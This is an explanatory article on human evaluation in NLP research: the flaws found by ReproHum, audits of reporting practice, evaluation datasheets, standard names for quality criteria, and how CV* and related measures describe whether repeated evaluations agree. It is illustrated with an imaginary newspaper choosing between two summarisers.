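"Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP", a 2024 journal article by Thomson, Reiter and Belz, lists the flaws. Reiter summarises them in *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments* (2024) and adds that every paper the project tried to repeat had some. The flaws below are real, but the numbers come from the newspaper's imaginary comparison, in which A scores 4.1 for faithfulness and B 3.9.

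Some scripts showed raters the wrong texts. Suppose a script places A's summary next to the wrong article in 10 of 100 cases, and raters rightly give those summaries a 1. A's average falls to 3.79, and B wins. Another script failed to shuffle the texts as intended. If B's summaries always come last and raters get stricter as they tire, B loses points for its position. Researchers can also make mistakes when they combine the scores. In one experiment, they used a preferred rater's judgments instead of an average.

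Badly designed forms led raters to enter the wrong data. In a spreadsheet, for instance, a rater who skips a row may put every later score next to the wrong summary. If a tenth of all scores are recorded for the wrong system, the expected gap between A and B shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. Errors like this tend to make a real difference harder to detect, unless the form causes more of them for one system.

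Researchers also excluded raters or scores improperly. If 20 raters do equal amounts of work, and ten favour system A by half a point while ten favour system B by half a point, the systems are tied. If the researchers then remove three of B's supporters as outliers, A leads by about 0.09 points on average. Honest researchers can do this too, because a rater who disagrees with the whole research team can easily look careless.

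Sometimes researchers intervened while an experiment was running. In one case they gave attention checks to only some raters. Those who failed could not continue, but their finished work still counted. Random answers from careless raters would narrow the gap between A and B. Another laboratory could not apply the same checks, because the researchers could no longer say what they had used. In a different experiment, the paper reported that raters did equal amounts of work, but the files showed very unequal amounts. If one keen rater supplies 300 of the newspaper's 600 scores, that person's opinion makes up half of the result.

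Good ratings can still mislead readers if the paper reports them wrongly. The team found published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were. If someone types B's 3.9 as 4.2, readers will pick the wrong system. Such errors can be hard to resolve even with the data. Belz and Thomson describe how two laboratories used the raw responses from an experiment by Atanasova and colleagues (2020) on explanations for fact-checks to recalculate its scores. Their results matched neither the published scores nor each other. The original scores may be wrong, or the calculation may have included a step that nobody recorded.

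The ethical problems included revealing the IDs of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each ReproHum laboratory needed approval from an ethics committee, so a problem like this can stop others from repeating the study exactly, even though it doesn't affect the scores. The laboratories also set pay by a common procedure for fair wages. If the original raters earned less, the repetition might attract different people and get different scores.

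Reiter calls some of the flaws serious, but the published list doesn't show how many of them reversed a conclusion. Wrong conclusions could therefore be much rarer than flaws, even if flaws are nearly universal.

### Which remedies would catch which flaws?

Piloting, or trying the experiment on a few people first, is a cheap way to find a confusing form or unclear instructions, but it can easily miss rare bugs. If a script shows the wrong text for 2% of items, a pilot of 20 items has only a one-in-three chance of including an affected item. Piloting also doesn't guarantee good raters. Most of Schmidtová and colleagues' crowd workers failed the attention checks despite three pilots.

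To catch bugs, Thomson and Belz (2024) recommend writing the whole procedure as code in advance and testing it with invented responses, in *(Mostly) Automatic Experiment Execution for Human Evaluations of NLP Systems*. In their example, 90 simulated raters give 3,240 scores to three systems. When the scores were random, the analysis correctly found no significant difference between the systems. When each system had its own fixed score (2, 3 or 4), the analysis found a difference and perfect agreement between raters. When the scores varied around those values, it still found the difference, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, fell to 0.40.

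A trial run like this would expose a script that averages scores wrongly, but not a summary placed next to the wrong article, because the invented ratings don't depend on the texts. Someone also has to check that the texts match. The example used no real raters or texts, so it shows that the method is practical, but not how many errors it prevents. Reiter also suggests generating a paper's tables directly from the data, which would prevent typing errors like the 4.2.

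Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis, the rules for excluding data and the planned analysis before collecting any responses. The newspaper could then remove B's three supporters only if they broke a rule it had already announced. Researchers can still explore the data afterwards, as long as they label this as a later analysis. Thomson and Belz found a need for such rules when they examined 20 papers whose authors had shared materials with the project. None of the papers that excluded responses recorded how, and in 13 of the 20 it was unclear whether any responses were excluded. But pre-registration doesn't fix bugs or bad rules, and it only works if somebody compares the plan with the finished paper.

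Peer reviewers can't easily do such checks at the moment. Reiter points out that they usually can't see the code or try the form, and that when a paper does mention exclusions, the details are easy to miss. Reiter doubts that big conferences can change this, since they review so many papers in so little time, but thinks journals could ask specialists to check statistics and forms, as medical journals often do.

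Access to the data could make fatal flaws much easier to find. In a 2020 study that Reiter cites, Carlisle looked for worthless "zombie" papers among submissions to a medical journal, and identified 1% as zombies from reading the papers alone and 26% with access to detailed data. Reiter guesses that a similar analysis of NLP papers would find at least as many fatal flaws.

Journals can also correct papers after publication, but they seldom do. TACL told Reiter that it had published one correction to experimental results between 2013 and 2022. Top medical journals run discussion boards where readers can question a paper. Reiter proposes that NLP journals flag papers whose authors can't resolve the problems readers raise, including missing data. A flag would warn a newspaper that was about to rely on a faulty comparison. Flagging would also mean naming the papers publicly. The ReproHum team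 chose not to name them when it listed the flaws, to protect the authors' reputations.

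## What do papers leave out, and have checklists and datasheets helped?

The ReproHum team had to email so many authors because the papers did not contain enough detail to repeat the experiments. NLG researchers already knew about this problem. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) examined all 578 papers from the main specialist NLG conferences between 2000 and 2019, and found 165 with a human evaluation.

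These 165 papers contained 478 evaluations, counting each quality criterion separately. The researchers did not define the criterion for 279 (58%), did not print the question that raters answered for 311 (65%), and did not even name the criterion for 98. In five papers, Howcroft and colleagues could not tell how the researchers had collected the judgments, for instance whether raters had scored or ranked the texts.

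### The same name for different things

Howcroft and colleagues found 204 different names for criteria in the papers they reviewed. When they grouped the evaluations by what raters seemed to have judged, they ended up with 71 distinct criteria. Many names were synonyms, but a single name could also cover several criteria. When papers reported "fluency", some raters had judged grammar, others how easy the text was to read, and others whether it sounded human. "Readability" had ten meanings and "coherence" had eight.

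Suppose two studies compare the newspaper's summarisers, A and B, for fluency. In the first, raters look only for grammatical mistakes, and the systems tie. In the second, raters judge how natural the summaries sound, and A scores higher. A reader who sees only the word "fluency" will think the studies contradict each other, although both results may be correct.

Some researchers also asked about more than one criterion in a single question. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 such cases, such as a question about how grammatical and readable a text is. One rater could give a summary with perfect grammar and clumsy sentences a 5 while another gave it a 2, and the scores wouldn't show which property each rater had judged.

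The exact counts are uncertain because the grouping required much guesswork. When nine members of the team independently coded a test set of ten papers, their agreement on the criterion was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12. The five most consistent members reached only 0.25. A different team might have found 60 criteria, or 90. But part of the disagreement came from the papers' failure to explain what raters had judged, which is the problem the review was meant to measure.

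### Two audits of newer papers

Two audits from 2026 cover more recent work. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in full and looked for 20 details in each. They gave a paper credit for any information about a detail, even if it was too vague to use. The median paper still had only 7. Five papers had more than 13, and none had all 20. Some details don't apply to every study, but Mei and colleagues would expect most studies to report 15 or 16.

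Nearly all of these papers (98%) named their criteria, but only about half explained why they chose them. Agreement between raters was reported in 46%, and 28% shared the form that raters used or a picture of it. Just under 10% gave a standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval, which readers need to judge how much the averages might change with other raters or texts. No paper reported a power analysis, a calculation of how many judgments a study needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size.

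For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to cover more papers. It extracted details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Each task is a set of judgments that people made under the same instructions. In about half of the tasks, people evaluated a model's output, and many of the others were for building datasets. To check Gemini's work, the researchers coded 72 tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. Gemini matched the settled answers 80% of the time, about as often as two people working independently had matched each other.

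The two audits' figures are similar for some details and very different for others. The table shows the share of papers (Mei and colleagues) or tasks (Kunilovskaya and colleagues) that included each detail.

| Detail | Mei and colleagues | Kunilovskaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Number of texts | 85% | 86% |
| Number of raters | 77% | 63% |
| Where raters came from | 35% (recruitment platform) | 90% (any source, such as students or the authors) |
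| Instructions | 52% (any description of the task) | 34% (enough to repeat the work) |
| Pay | 29% (payment to raters) | 56% (includes unpaid work) |
| Training | 22% (any step to ensure quality) | 19% (training only) |

The gap in recruitment reporting comes mostly from different definitions. If a paper says that "three graduate students rated the summaries", Kunilovskaya and colleagues count the source of the raters as reported. Mei and colleagues required the paper to name the platform used to find raters, such as Prolific, so they would usually count recruitment as missing from the same paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues were stricter about instructions, requiring guidelines that another team could use, in an appendix or at a link, while Mei and colleagues accepted a description of the task.

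These figures suggest that readers can usually find out roughly who the raters were, but seldom how the researchers found, trained and instructed them. Even the rough description may overstate the raters' expertise. In the first audit, half of the papers that described their raters called them experts, a word that some ReproHum authors had used for graduate students or colleagues.

Both audits have limits. Mei and colleagues covered only long-form generation and, when a paper had several human evaluations, looked at the first. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation". Authors who mention their raters in the abstract probably describe them better than most, so the true rates may be lower. The model was also less accurate than its average on some details, matching the settled answer in 59% of cases for recruitment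 and 72% for guidelines. Some mistakes, such as taking students for crowd workers, wouldn't change the totals, but the 90% and the 34% are still rough.

### Evaluations get less care than datasets

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that researchers who collected judgments to evaluate a model reported less throughout the eight years than researchers who collected them to build a dataset. Evaluation papers more often left out recruitment, pay, training and quality checks.

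One possible reason is that the labels are the main product of a dataset paper, so reviewers ask how the authors made them. In a paper about a new summariser, the human evaluation may be a single table near the end, even though it is often the best evidence that the summariser works. Researchers who use human ratings to check an LLM judge have even more reason to describe those ratings, yet Mei and colleagues saw no obvious improvement in those papers.

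A missing detail doesn't prove that the researchers skipped a step. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found rater training reported for 19% of the tasks, but they note that many other teams may have trained their raters and left this out to save space. Researchers who answered ReproHum's emails could often supply details missing from their papers.

Researchers may take a step without reporting it, but how likely that is probably depends on the step. A power analysis takes one sentence to report and makes a study look more careful, so few researchers would do one and leave it out. None of 284 papers reported one, which suggests that hardly anyone does them. Researchers have more reason to leave out agreement between raters, because a low figure makes a study look worse. About half of the papers with more than one rater reported agreement, and some of the others may have calculated it and left it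 out because it was low. If so, the published figures are higher than is typical across all studies.

### A datasheet for the newspaper's study

Howcroft and colleagues ended their review with a short list of what every paper should report: the system's task, its input and output, the name and definition of each criterion, the method of collecting responses, and the exact instructions. Shimorina and Belz (2021), in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0*, drew partly on this work to create a standard form (HEDS). It uses multiple-choice questions where possible, so that readers can compare studies without interpreting each author's prose.

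*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) lists 20 of the form's questions and notes that researchers can answer most of them before a study begins. The newspaper might fill in some of the fields like this:

| Question | The newspaper's answer |
|---|---|
| How many systems and outputs? | Two systems, 100 summaries from each |
| How did you select the outputs? | 100 random articles from last year; both systems summarised every article |
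| What is the statistical power? | Not calculated |
| Who are the raters? | 60 adults who read news weekly, recruited on Prolific |
| What training do they get? | Five practice summaries, with the correct answers explained |
| How do you ensure quality? | One item in ten is a check; we replace anyone who fails two and discard all their scores |
| What do raters see? | The full article, one summary and a five-point scale (screenshot attached) |
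| What type of quality do they judge? | Faithfulness: whether the article supports every statement in the summary |
| How do you process the responses? | Average the three scores for each summary, then average across each system's summaries |

Filling in the form early can improve the study as well as the record. If the newspaper would have to give the awkward answer "Not calculated", it can still address the problem before it pays 60 people. By stating its rule about failed checks, it also decides in advance whose scores to discard, as it would with pre-registration.

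Each form covers one experiment, which *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* defines as one set of comparable systems tested with one design. Raters may judge several criteria in the same experiment. If the newspaper also hired editors to mark errors in the summaries, it would need a second form. Separate forms add work, but they make sense because a single description of two experiments easily leaves readers unsure which raters did what.

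Belz and Thomson (2025) revised the form in *HEDS 3.0* after using it in many experiments, including repetitions of earlier studies. They improved the questions and guidance and added a tool for filling it in. One aim was to make people's answers more consistent. Forms are not much easier to compare than papers if two researchers would describe the same experiment differently.

A datasheet records what researchers believe they did. If a script shows raters the wrong article, researchers who don't notice will still report that raters saw the right one. A datasheet also doesn't preserve the texts that were evaluated, and many of the researchers ReproHum contacted could no longer find theirs.

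### Standard names for criteria

The newspaper calls its criterion "faithfulness", and another team might call the same thing "accuracy" or "correctness". A definition helps someone who reads both papers, but not someone who searches for earlier studies of the same property or wants to combine their results. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) therefore proposes a standard set of names and definitions. Researchers could keep their own terms and state which standard criterion each one corresponds to.

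The 71 criteria in the 2020 review show how such a system can work. Their names are clumsy but precise. Some criteria concern a text's form, some its content and some both. Depending on the criterion, raters judge the text on its own, against the input or against the outside world. The newspaper's "faithfulness" criterion is "correctness of outputs relative to input (content)". If an article wrongly reports that a bridge opened in 2019, a summary that repeats the date is correct relative to the input but incorrect relative to an "external frame of reference", which is a separate criterion. A newspaper that wants to avoid printing falsehoods may care about both.

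The review arranged its criteria in a hierarchy. For example, it placed grammar and spelling under the broader criterion of correctness of form. If one study measured grammar and another measured spelling, a reader could see that the two criteria are related but not the same.

Standard names make it easier to tell which studies are comparable, but someone still has to choose the right name. The low agreement in the 2020 review shows how hard this is for outsiders who have only the paper. The original researchers know what they asked, so they should find it easier. Even when two studies use the same name, their raters may have read different instructions and understood the task differently.

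### Did the 2022 checklist change anything?

The ACL conferences introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022, a set of questions about data, annotation and ethics that authors answer when they submit a paper. Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared papers from the four years before the checklist with papers from the four years after. Their figures are shares of annotation tasks.

| Detail reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
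|---|---|---|
| Guidelines that others could use | 20% | 40% |
| Training | 13% | 21% |
| Whether raters were paid | 38% | 63% |
| Total number of raters | 50% | 68% |
| Number of raters for each text | 69% | 63% |

Most of these figures rose considerably, but the rise may not be entirely due to the checklist, because reporting was already improving before 2022. To allow for this, Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details reported. They then estimated the earlier trend and compared later scores with those expected if that trend had continued.

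Suppose, for example, that the average score is 30% in 2018 and rises by three points a year to 39% in 2021, then goes to 43%, 44%, 45% and 46% over the next four years. The average for 2022–2025 is ten points higher than for 2018–2021. But if the old trend had continued, the score would have reached 51% by 2025, so there is no sign that the checklist sped up the improvement.

The real results look much like this. The score rose slightly in 2022, but not by enough to be evidence of a substantial effect, and then improved more slowly than before. More papers now evaluate models, and those papers report less, which could have lowered the average. However, the scores for evaluations and for datasets levelled off at about the same time, so the changing mix of papers can't fully explain the slowdown.

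The checklist may still have helped. The analysis has only eight yearly averages, and nobody knows whether the early improvement would have continued without the checklist, since the easiest improvements may have come first. The conferences also adopted it at different times, and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had introduced a similar one in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits before the official start. Scores at the three largest conferences in the sample became more alike after 2022, so the checklist may have helped set a common standard without raising the average much.

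An earlier ACL checklist, from 2020, seems to have had more success with other kinds of information. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) analysed 10,405 responses to it and found that, after its introduction, authors more often reported their models' efficiency and training settings. Researchers can usually copy such details from a file, but rater training and the handling of disagreements are harder to reconstruct if nobody wrote them down at the time. Some of the improvement before 2022 may have come from this earlier checklist, which makes the effect of the later one harder to test.

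### What researchers say they share

In the 2024 survey by Thomson and colleagues, 66% of the 149 respondents said they always or frequently release full details of their human evaluations, including the form and the instructions. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Mei and colleagues, who found the form in 28% of papers.

The two figures don't measure the same thing, and the respondents may share more than most. Of the 149 respondents, 41 had not run a human evaluation in the previous five years, so some may have described what they would do. But another answer also looks optimistic. Of the 108 who had run one, 60% said they usually add a human evaluation when they report automatic scores. Thomson and colleagues compare this with a review by Belz and colleagues of ACL papers from 2022 to 2024, in which only 21 of 115 papers with any evaluation had a human one.

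When the same survey ran in 2022, with a similar mix of respondents, 61% said they usually release full details. The rise to 66% could easily be chance. When Thomson and colleagues combined the questions into three themes, efforts to repeat research and awareness of the issue had both increased significantly, but steps that make one's own work easier to repeat had not. Over the same two years, the share of respondents happy with how their field handles reproducibility fell from 17% to 9%.

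### Who pays for the paperwork, and who checks it?

Better records take time. Mei and colleagues accept that teams working on fast-changing models may reasonably put speed first, but argue that any human evaluation needs a basic description, which can fit into one paragraph. Poor records also take up other people's time. Members of the team behind the 2020 review needed 25 to 30 minutes to find the relevant details in a single paper, or roughly 70 to 80 hours for all 165, when an author could have written most of those details down once.

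Some of the reporting could be automated. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a standard summary of a model's evaluations, which they suggest software could draft from existing technical documents for the authors to check. A program that runs a human evaluation could similarly fill in the number of raters and texts. Information about the raters needs more care. Their age or politics may matter for judgments of hate speech, but Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that reporting rules shouldn't push researchers to collect sensitive personal data they don't need.

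The more serious objection is that authors complete the checklists themselves and, according to Mei and colleagues, reviewers rarely verify the answers. Magnusson and colleagues found that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. This may be because careful researchers write better papers and can also answer "yes" more often, but an author who is unsure still has a reason to answer "yes".

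Language models could make checking cheaper. The extraction for *Who Annotates in NLP?* cost €8,300, or about €5 for each paper in the results. A conference could use a similar program to point out missing details and ask the authors about them. It shouldn't reject papers on that basis, because the program makes too many mistakes about individual papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also advise against using it to criticise particular authors.

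A program that only looks for missing details would also overlook wrong ones. Mei and colleagues wrote an example paragraph about their own study to show how little space a good description takes. The paragraph reports 73% agreement on yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section reports 81% and 0.51. Either passage would justify a "yes" on a checklist that asks whether a paper reports agreement.

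## Do the results hold when an evaluation is repeated?

Suppose a laboratory repeats the newspaper's comparison with new raters, and the faithfulness scores fall from 4.1 to 3.6 for A and from 3.9 to 3.4 for B. One researcher might call this a success because A still scores higher, while another might call it a failure because both scores fell. Researchers who repeat evaluations often don't state which standard they used.

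*QRA++* (Belz, 2025) proposes a common set of measures of reproducibility. They express reproducibility as a matter of degree rather than as a pass or fail, and they can cover all available studies of the same experiment at once. Researchers have also started using them in other fields. For example, *RecourseBench* (2026) applies them to methods that tell people how to get a different decision from an automated system.

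### Four kinds of result

Belz distinguishes four kinds of result, which need different measures:

| Kind of result | The newspaper's example | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| A single score | A's average of 4.1 | CV*, the spread of the score across studies |
| A set of scores | The averages of all the systems | Correlation between studies |
| Labels on texts | Which summaries raters marked as unfaithful | Kappa for two studies, Krippendorff's alpha for more |
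| A finding | A is more faithful than B | P, the share of system pairs that come out in the same order |

Correlation can be measured with Pearson's r, which is 1 if the scores in one study rise in a straight line with the scores in the other, or with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same. For labels, Belz treats each study as one rater and measures agreement in the usual way. This comparison requires the original raw responses, which laboratories often can't get, so the ReproNLP organisers report only the other three measures.

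P is the simplest measure. Four systems form six pairs, and if five of those pairs have the same winner in both studies, P is 5/6, or about 0.83.

### How to calculate CV*

CV* = (1 + 1/(4*n*)) × *s*\* / |*m*|

Here *n* is the number of studies, *m* is their mean score, and *s*\* is the standard deviation, corrected because small samples tend to make it too low. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100. They also shift any scale that doesn't start at zero so that it does, because otherwise the same answers would give a lower CV\* on a scale from 1 to 5 than on a scale from 0 to 4.

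Yao and colleagues (2022) had five raters judge how readable machine-written questions and answers about children's stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their own system scored 4.71, and in a 2025 repetition it scored 3.85. The calculation goes like this:

1. Subtract 1 from both scores, which gives 3.71 and 2.85. Their mean is 3.28.
2. The ordinary standard deviation of two numbers is their difference divided by √2, so 0.86/1.414 = 0.608.
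3. For two studies, the correction is to divide by 0.798, which gives *s*\* = 0.762.
4. With *n* = 2, the first factor is 1 + 1/8 = 1.125. CV* is 1.125 × 0.762/3.28 = 0.261, or 26.1 after multiplying by 100.

With only two studies, the constants almost cancel out, and CV* is very nearly the difference between the two scores as a percentage of their mean (0.86/3.28 = 26.2%). A CV* of 26 therefore means that the two scores differ by about a quarter of their mean.

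In the 2025 overview of ReproNLP, Belz and colleagues call values up to about 10 good, values between about 10 and 30 medium, and higher values poor. They chose these bands after looking at the repetitions available so far, so "good" means good by the standards of human evaluation. Other sciences have very different standards. Belz cites figures from biology that range from under 10 for enzyme tests to over 300 for some measurements of viruses.

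The bands can mislead a newspaper that only wants to know which system to buy. In the imaginary repetition above, where A and B both lose half a point, CV* is about 18, which is only in the medium band, although A still scores higher. If the second study had given A 4.0 and B 4.1, CV* would have averaged 5, which is in the good band, but the newspaper would have bought the other system.

### Five experiments from 2025

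Laboratories in the ReproHum project repeated six experiments for ReproNLP 2025. Five of these experiments show how much the outcomes of repetitions can vary. Each CV* value in the table is an average over all the systems in that experiment.

| Original study | What raters did | Raters: original / repetition | CV* | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues (2021) | Picked the most and least informative of four summaries | 7 / 7 | 1.1 | 6 of 6 |
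| Hosking and Lapata (2021) | Chose which of two rewritten questions was closer in meaning to the original | unknown / 120 and 120 | 4.1 | 6 of 6, twice |
| Yao and colleagues (2022) | Rated readability from 1 to 5 | 5 / 5 | 25.9 | 3 of 3 |
| Reif and colleagues (2022) | Rated from 0 to 100 how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning | 6 / 6 | 29.9 | 6 of 15 |
| August and colleagues (2022) | Decided whether a definition contained an error | 2 / 2 | 58.7 | 1 of 3 |

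The summaries in Bai and colleagues' experiment were in a different language from the articles. On a scale from −1 to 1, the human-written summaries scored 0.26 in the original evaluation and 0.25 in the repetition, and the best system scored 0.06 and then 0.08. The CV* is the lowest so far for any human evaluation in the ReproNLP series.

Two laboratories repeated Hosking and Lapata's experiment, and both found almost the same scores as the original. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best system scored 58, 57 and 57 in the three experiments, and the worst scored −39, −46 and −45. The laboratories recruited raters on Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk, so the result held with different people on a different platform.

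The result may have held because the task was easy. Steen and Markert (2025), in *ReproHum #0744-02*, found that the best system copied the question unchanged 46% of the time, which keeps the meaning. The worst system often left markers for unknown words in its output. They replaced the raters with a few rules: prefer a copy, otherwise prefer the question without such a marker, otherwise choose at random. These rules gave scores close to the human ones, except that the two middle systems swapped places.

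The repetitions differ on those same two systems. Hosking and Lapata had concluded that their new system, Separator, kept the meaning better than one called Latent BoW. Steen and Markert's raters preferred Separator in 53% of direct comparisons, which wasn't a significant difference overall. The other laboratory, Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, did find a significant difference. Separator came out ahead both times, so both repetitions count as upholding the finding under P.

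When Yao and colleagues' experiment was repeated, scores fell for all three sets of questions and answers, including the human-written set, but their order stayed the same. The new raters seem to have been stricter with everything. Scores fell by an average of 0.79 points, and adding 0.79 back to each new score would reduce CV* from 25.9 to about 4.

When Reif and colleagues' experiment was repeated, the ranking changed in a way that stricter rating doesn't explain. Raters judged sentences that language models and other systems had rewritten to sound more positive. The original top system, which had only been told to paraphrase, fell from 90 to 46 and came last, while human-written sentences fell from 85 to 75 and came first.

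Part of the change in ranking is less serious than it looks, because five of the six original scores were between 85 and 90, and P gives a swap between two nearly equal systems the same weight as a large reversal. Four of the six pairs that kept their order involve the one system that was clearly behind in the original. But close original scores can't explain a fall of 44 points. Onderková, Lango and colleagues (2025), who ran the repetition, suspect in *ReproHum #0669-08* that the results were affected by their crowd workers having no practice session, unlike the professional raters in the original. They had to estimate the original scores by measuring the bars in a chart, since the original paper didn't print the numbers, but the estimates were accurate to about 0.3 points.

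August and colleagues had two raters check 300 machine-written definitions of scientific terms for errors. Both raters found an error in 16% of the definitions by the first system, 33% by the second and 67% by the third. In the repetition, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. The original results suggest that the third system makes errors in about four times as many definitions as the first, while the repetition suggests that all three are about equally bad.

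The result also depends on how researchers combine the two raters' answers. If one rater is enough to count a definition as wrong, the original rates become 38%, 52% and 86%, and the repeat's rates are 78% for every system. Florescu, Micluța-Câmpeanu and colleagues (2025), who repeated the experiment in *ReproHum #0033-05*, report that their two raters agreed less than the original pair (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, compared with 0.59).

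CV* depends on whether a study reports errors or correct answers. For the first system, the change from 16% to 57% incorrect definitions gives a CV* of 112. If the researchers had reported correct definitions instead, the same answers would have given a change from 84% to 43% and a CV* of 64. The average over the three systems would have fallen from 59 to 43, which is still poor. Researchers should therefore be careful when they compare CV* values for errors with values for quality.

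Two raters are sometimes enough for a stable ranking. August and colleagues also used two raters to measure the fluency of the same systems. When two laboratories repeated the fluency evaluation, most of the scores were clearly lower, but both laboratories ranked the systems in the original order.

### How often do the findings survive?

Adding up the pairs in the 2024 and 2025 overviews gives a rough overall answer. The 22 repetitions that ReproHum laboratories reported in those years put 116 of 154 pairs of systems (75%) in the same order as the original evaluations, and 11 of the 22 kept every pair in order. This is much better than chance, since random rankings would match on about half the pairs and would rarely match completely with three or more systems. But a newspaper that relies on a published ranking of two systems might reasonably want a higher rate of agreement than 75%.

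The 75% figure includes many pairs that were almost tied in the original evaluation. The authors may never have claimed a difference between them, so the main findings could have held up more often. On the other hand, these experiments all come from authors who answered emails and still had their files, so the rate for other experiments could be lower. The first round of repetitions also did worse in one respect, since Belz and Thomson (2023) report in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* that no repetition found the original ranking for every criterion.

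Sometimes two laboratories repeat the same experiment and get opposite results. Puduppully and Lapata (2021) had raters compare game summaries from several systems, including one that filled in fixed templates. On a scale from −100 to 100, the template system scored −62 for grammar in the original study and −23 in the first repetition, coming last both times. In the second repetition, it scored 17 and came first. The same happened for coherence and conciseness, and Belz and Thomson could not explain the difference.

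Repetitions of other experiments also disagreed. For Atanasova and colleagues' explanations of fact-checks, one laboratory upheld all three pairs and the other upheld only one. In Feng and colleagues' (2021) study of meeting summaries, the original scores had a correlation of 0.99 with one repetition and 0.01 with the other. A single repetition would have made the study look either very reliable or completely unreliable, depending on which laboratory did it.

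Gu and colleagues (2022) compared two summarisers, much like the newspaper. Raters ranked the two summaries of each document, so a lower average is better:

| | MemSum | NeuSum | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.38 | 1.57 | MemSum |
| First repetition | 1.27 | 1.33 | MemSum |
| Second repetition | 1.49 | 1.46 | NeuSum |

The first repetition has the same winner as the original, but its CV* with the original is 43. The second has a different winner, NeuSum, and a CV* of only 23. A reader who looked only at CV* would therefore choose the wrong repetition as support for the original finding. But NeuSum's margin in the second repetition is tiny, so it is weak evidence that NeuSum is better.

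Two repetitions can also agree with each other but not with the original. In a study of controlled text generation, Liu and colleagues (2021) asked raters which of two texts was more fluent, with ties allowed. The raters called a tie in 33% to 40% of cases, depending on the systems. When Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser repeated the evaluation in *ReproHum #0927-03*, the rate was only 19% to 23%, and a second laboratory found 28% to 32%. Both laboratories confirmed the same two of the four findings. Such agreement makes it more likely that something about the original was unusual, although both repetitions may have differed from it in the same unnoticed way.

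Even when the ranking holds, the amount of spread can depend on who repeats the experiment. According to Belz and Thomson, a different team repeated Yao and colleagues' readability experiment in 2024 and found a CV* of 4.8, compared with 25.9 in the 2025 repetition. The 2024 team wasn't a ReproHum partner and may not have followed the project's rules exactly. Combining all three studies gives a CV* of about 17.

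These conflicts are a good reason to repeat any important evaluation at least twice. But when the original and the two repetitions disagree, the extra study only shows that there is a problem. In 2025 the organisers also had language models judge the disputed texts, as a hint about which human result was the odd one out.

### Which evaluations repeat best?

The 2025 overview lists the properties of 26 single-criterion experiments from the past three years. Under the organisers' bands, reproducibility was good for eight, medium for 13 and poor for five. Belz and colleagues looked for properties that the more reproducible experiments shared.

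The clearest pattern is that experiments with more raters tended to give more repeatable results. Of the 14 experiments that the organisers count as having seven or more raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. Of the 11 experiments with six or fewer raters in every study, eight had a CV* above 25. The other three were below 10, but all came from a single study by Lin and colleagues (2022), in which the same people judged three criteria. We would expect this pattern if unusual raters' scores partly cancel out in a larger group.

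This doesn't prove that using more raters makes results more reproducible, because experiments with many raters differ in other ways. Researchers usually ran them on crowdsourcing platforms and asked simple questions about short texts. Small groups more often judged difficult material, such as summaries of long meetings. A hard task could make it more difficult both to recruit raters and to reproduce the results.

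Relative ratings also seemed to do better than direct ratings. The 11 experiments in which raters compared texts had an average CV* of 16.35, and the ten in which they scored each text separately had an average of 23.06. But most of the relative experiments had many raters and most of the direct ones had few. Splitting them by the number of raters gives these averages:

| | Six or fewer raters | Seven or more raters |
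|---|---|---|
| Relative rating | 31.0 (2 experiments) | 13.1 (9 experiments) |
| Direct rating | 27.1 (8 experiments) | 7.0 (2 experiments) |

Direct rating now has the lower CV* in both columns, so the number of raters could account for all of relative rating's advantage. Two of the cells contain only two experiments, however, so this is no reason to think that direct rating is more reproducible.

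The averages are fragile in other ways too. The medians reverse the order, at 20.5 for relative rating and 18.2 for direct rating. One of the relative experiments, a comparison of computer voices by Lux and Vu (2022), had a CV* of 41.1 as the laboratories ran it. The table uses 14.6, which assumes that the labels of two systems were accidentally swapped. That is plausible because switching them back makes one repetition match the original very closely, but nobody knows what happened. Using 41.1 would raise the relative average to 18.8. If we also used the 2024 repetition of Yao and colleagues' experiment instead of the later one, the direct average would fall to 21.0, a difference of only 2.2.

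Other choices make the difference larger. Two of the studies contribute three criteria each, judged by the same raters or the same kind of crowd. Counting each set of three as one result gives averages of about 15 for relative rating and 27 for direct rating. The table also mixes experiments with one and two repetitions, and the organisers warn that CV* values from different numbers of studies aren't directly comparable.

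Relative ratings should get a lower CV* even if the raters are no more consistent. If new raters are stricter, all the direct ratings can fall together, as they did for Yao and colleagues. When raters must choose between two texts, one system's score can rise only if the other's falls, so the average over all systems can't change. Relative rating therefore removes one source of variation, but it doesn't measure how good either system is.

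A third pattern is that the experiments with a CV* below 11 were slightly more likely to give raters at most three possible answers. Seven of those nine did, compared with ten of the other 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

Counting tasks had the two worst results. Kasner and Dušek (2022) counted repetitions in texts from six versions of their system, and a laboratory then counted them again:

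| Version | Original | Repetition | CV* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 3 stages | 0 | 13 | 199.4 |
| Full, 2 stages | 1 | 11 | 166.2 |
| Full, 1 stage | 79 | 156 | 65.3 |
| Filtered, 3 stages | 0 | 9 | 199.4 |
| Filtered, 2 stages | 0 | 10 | 199.4 |
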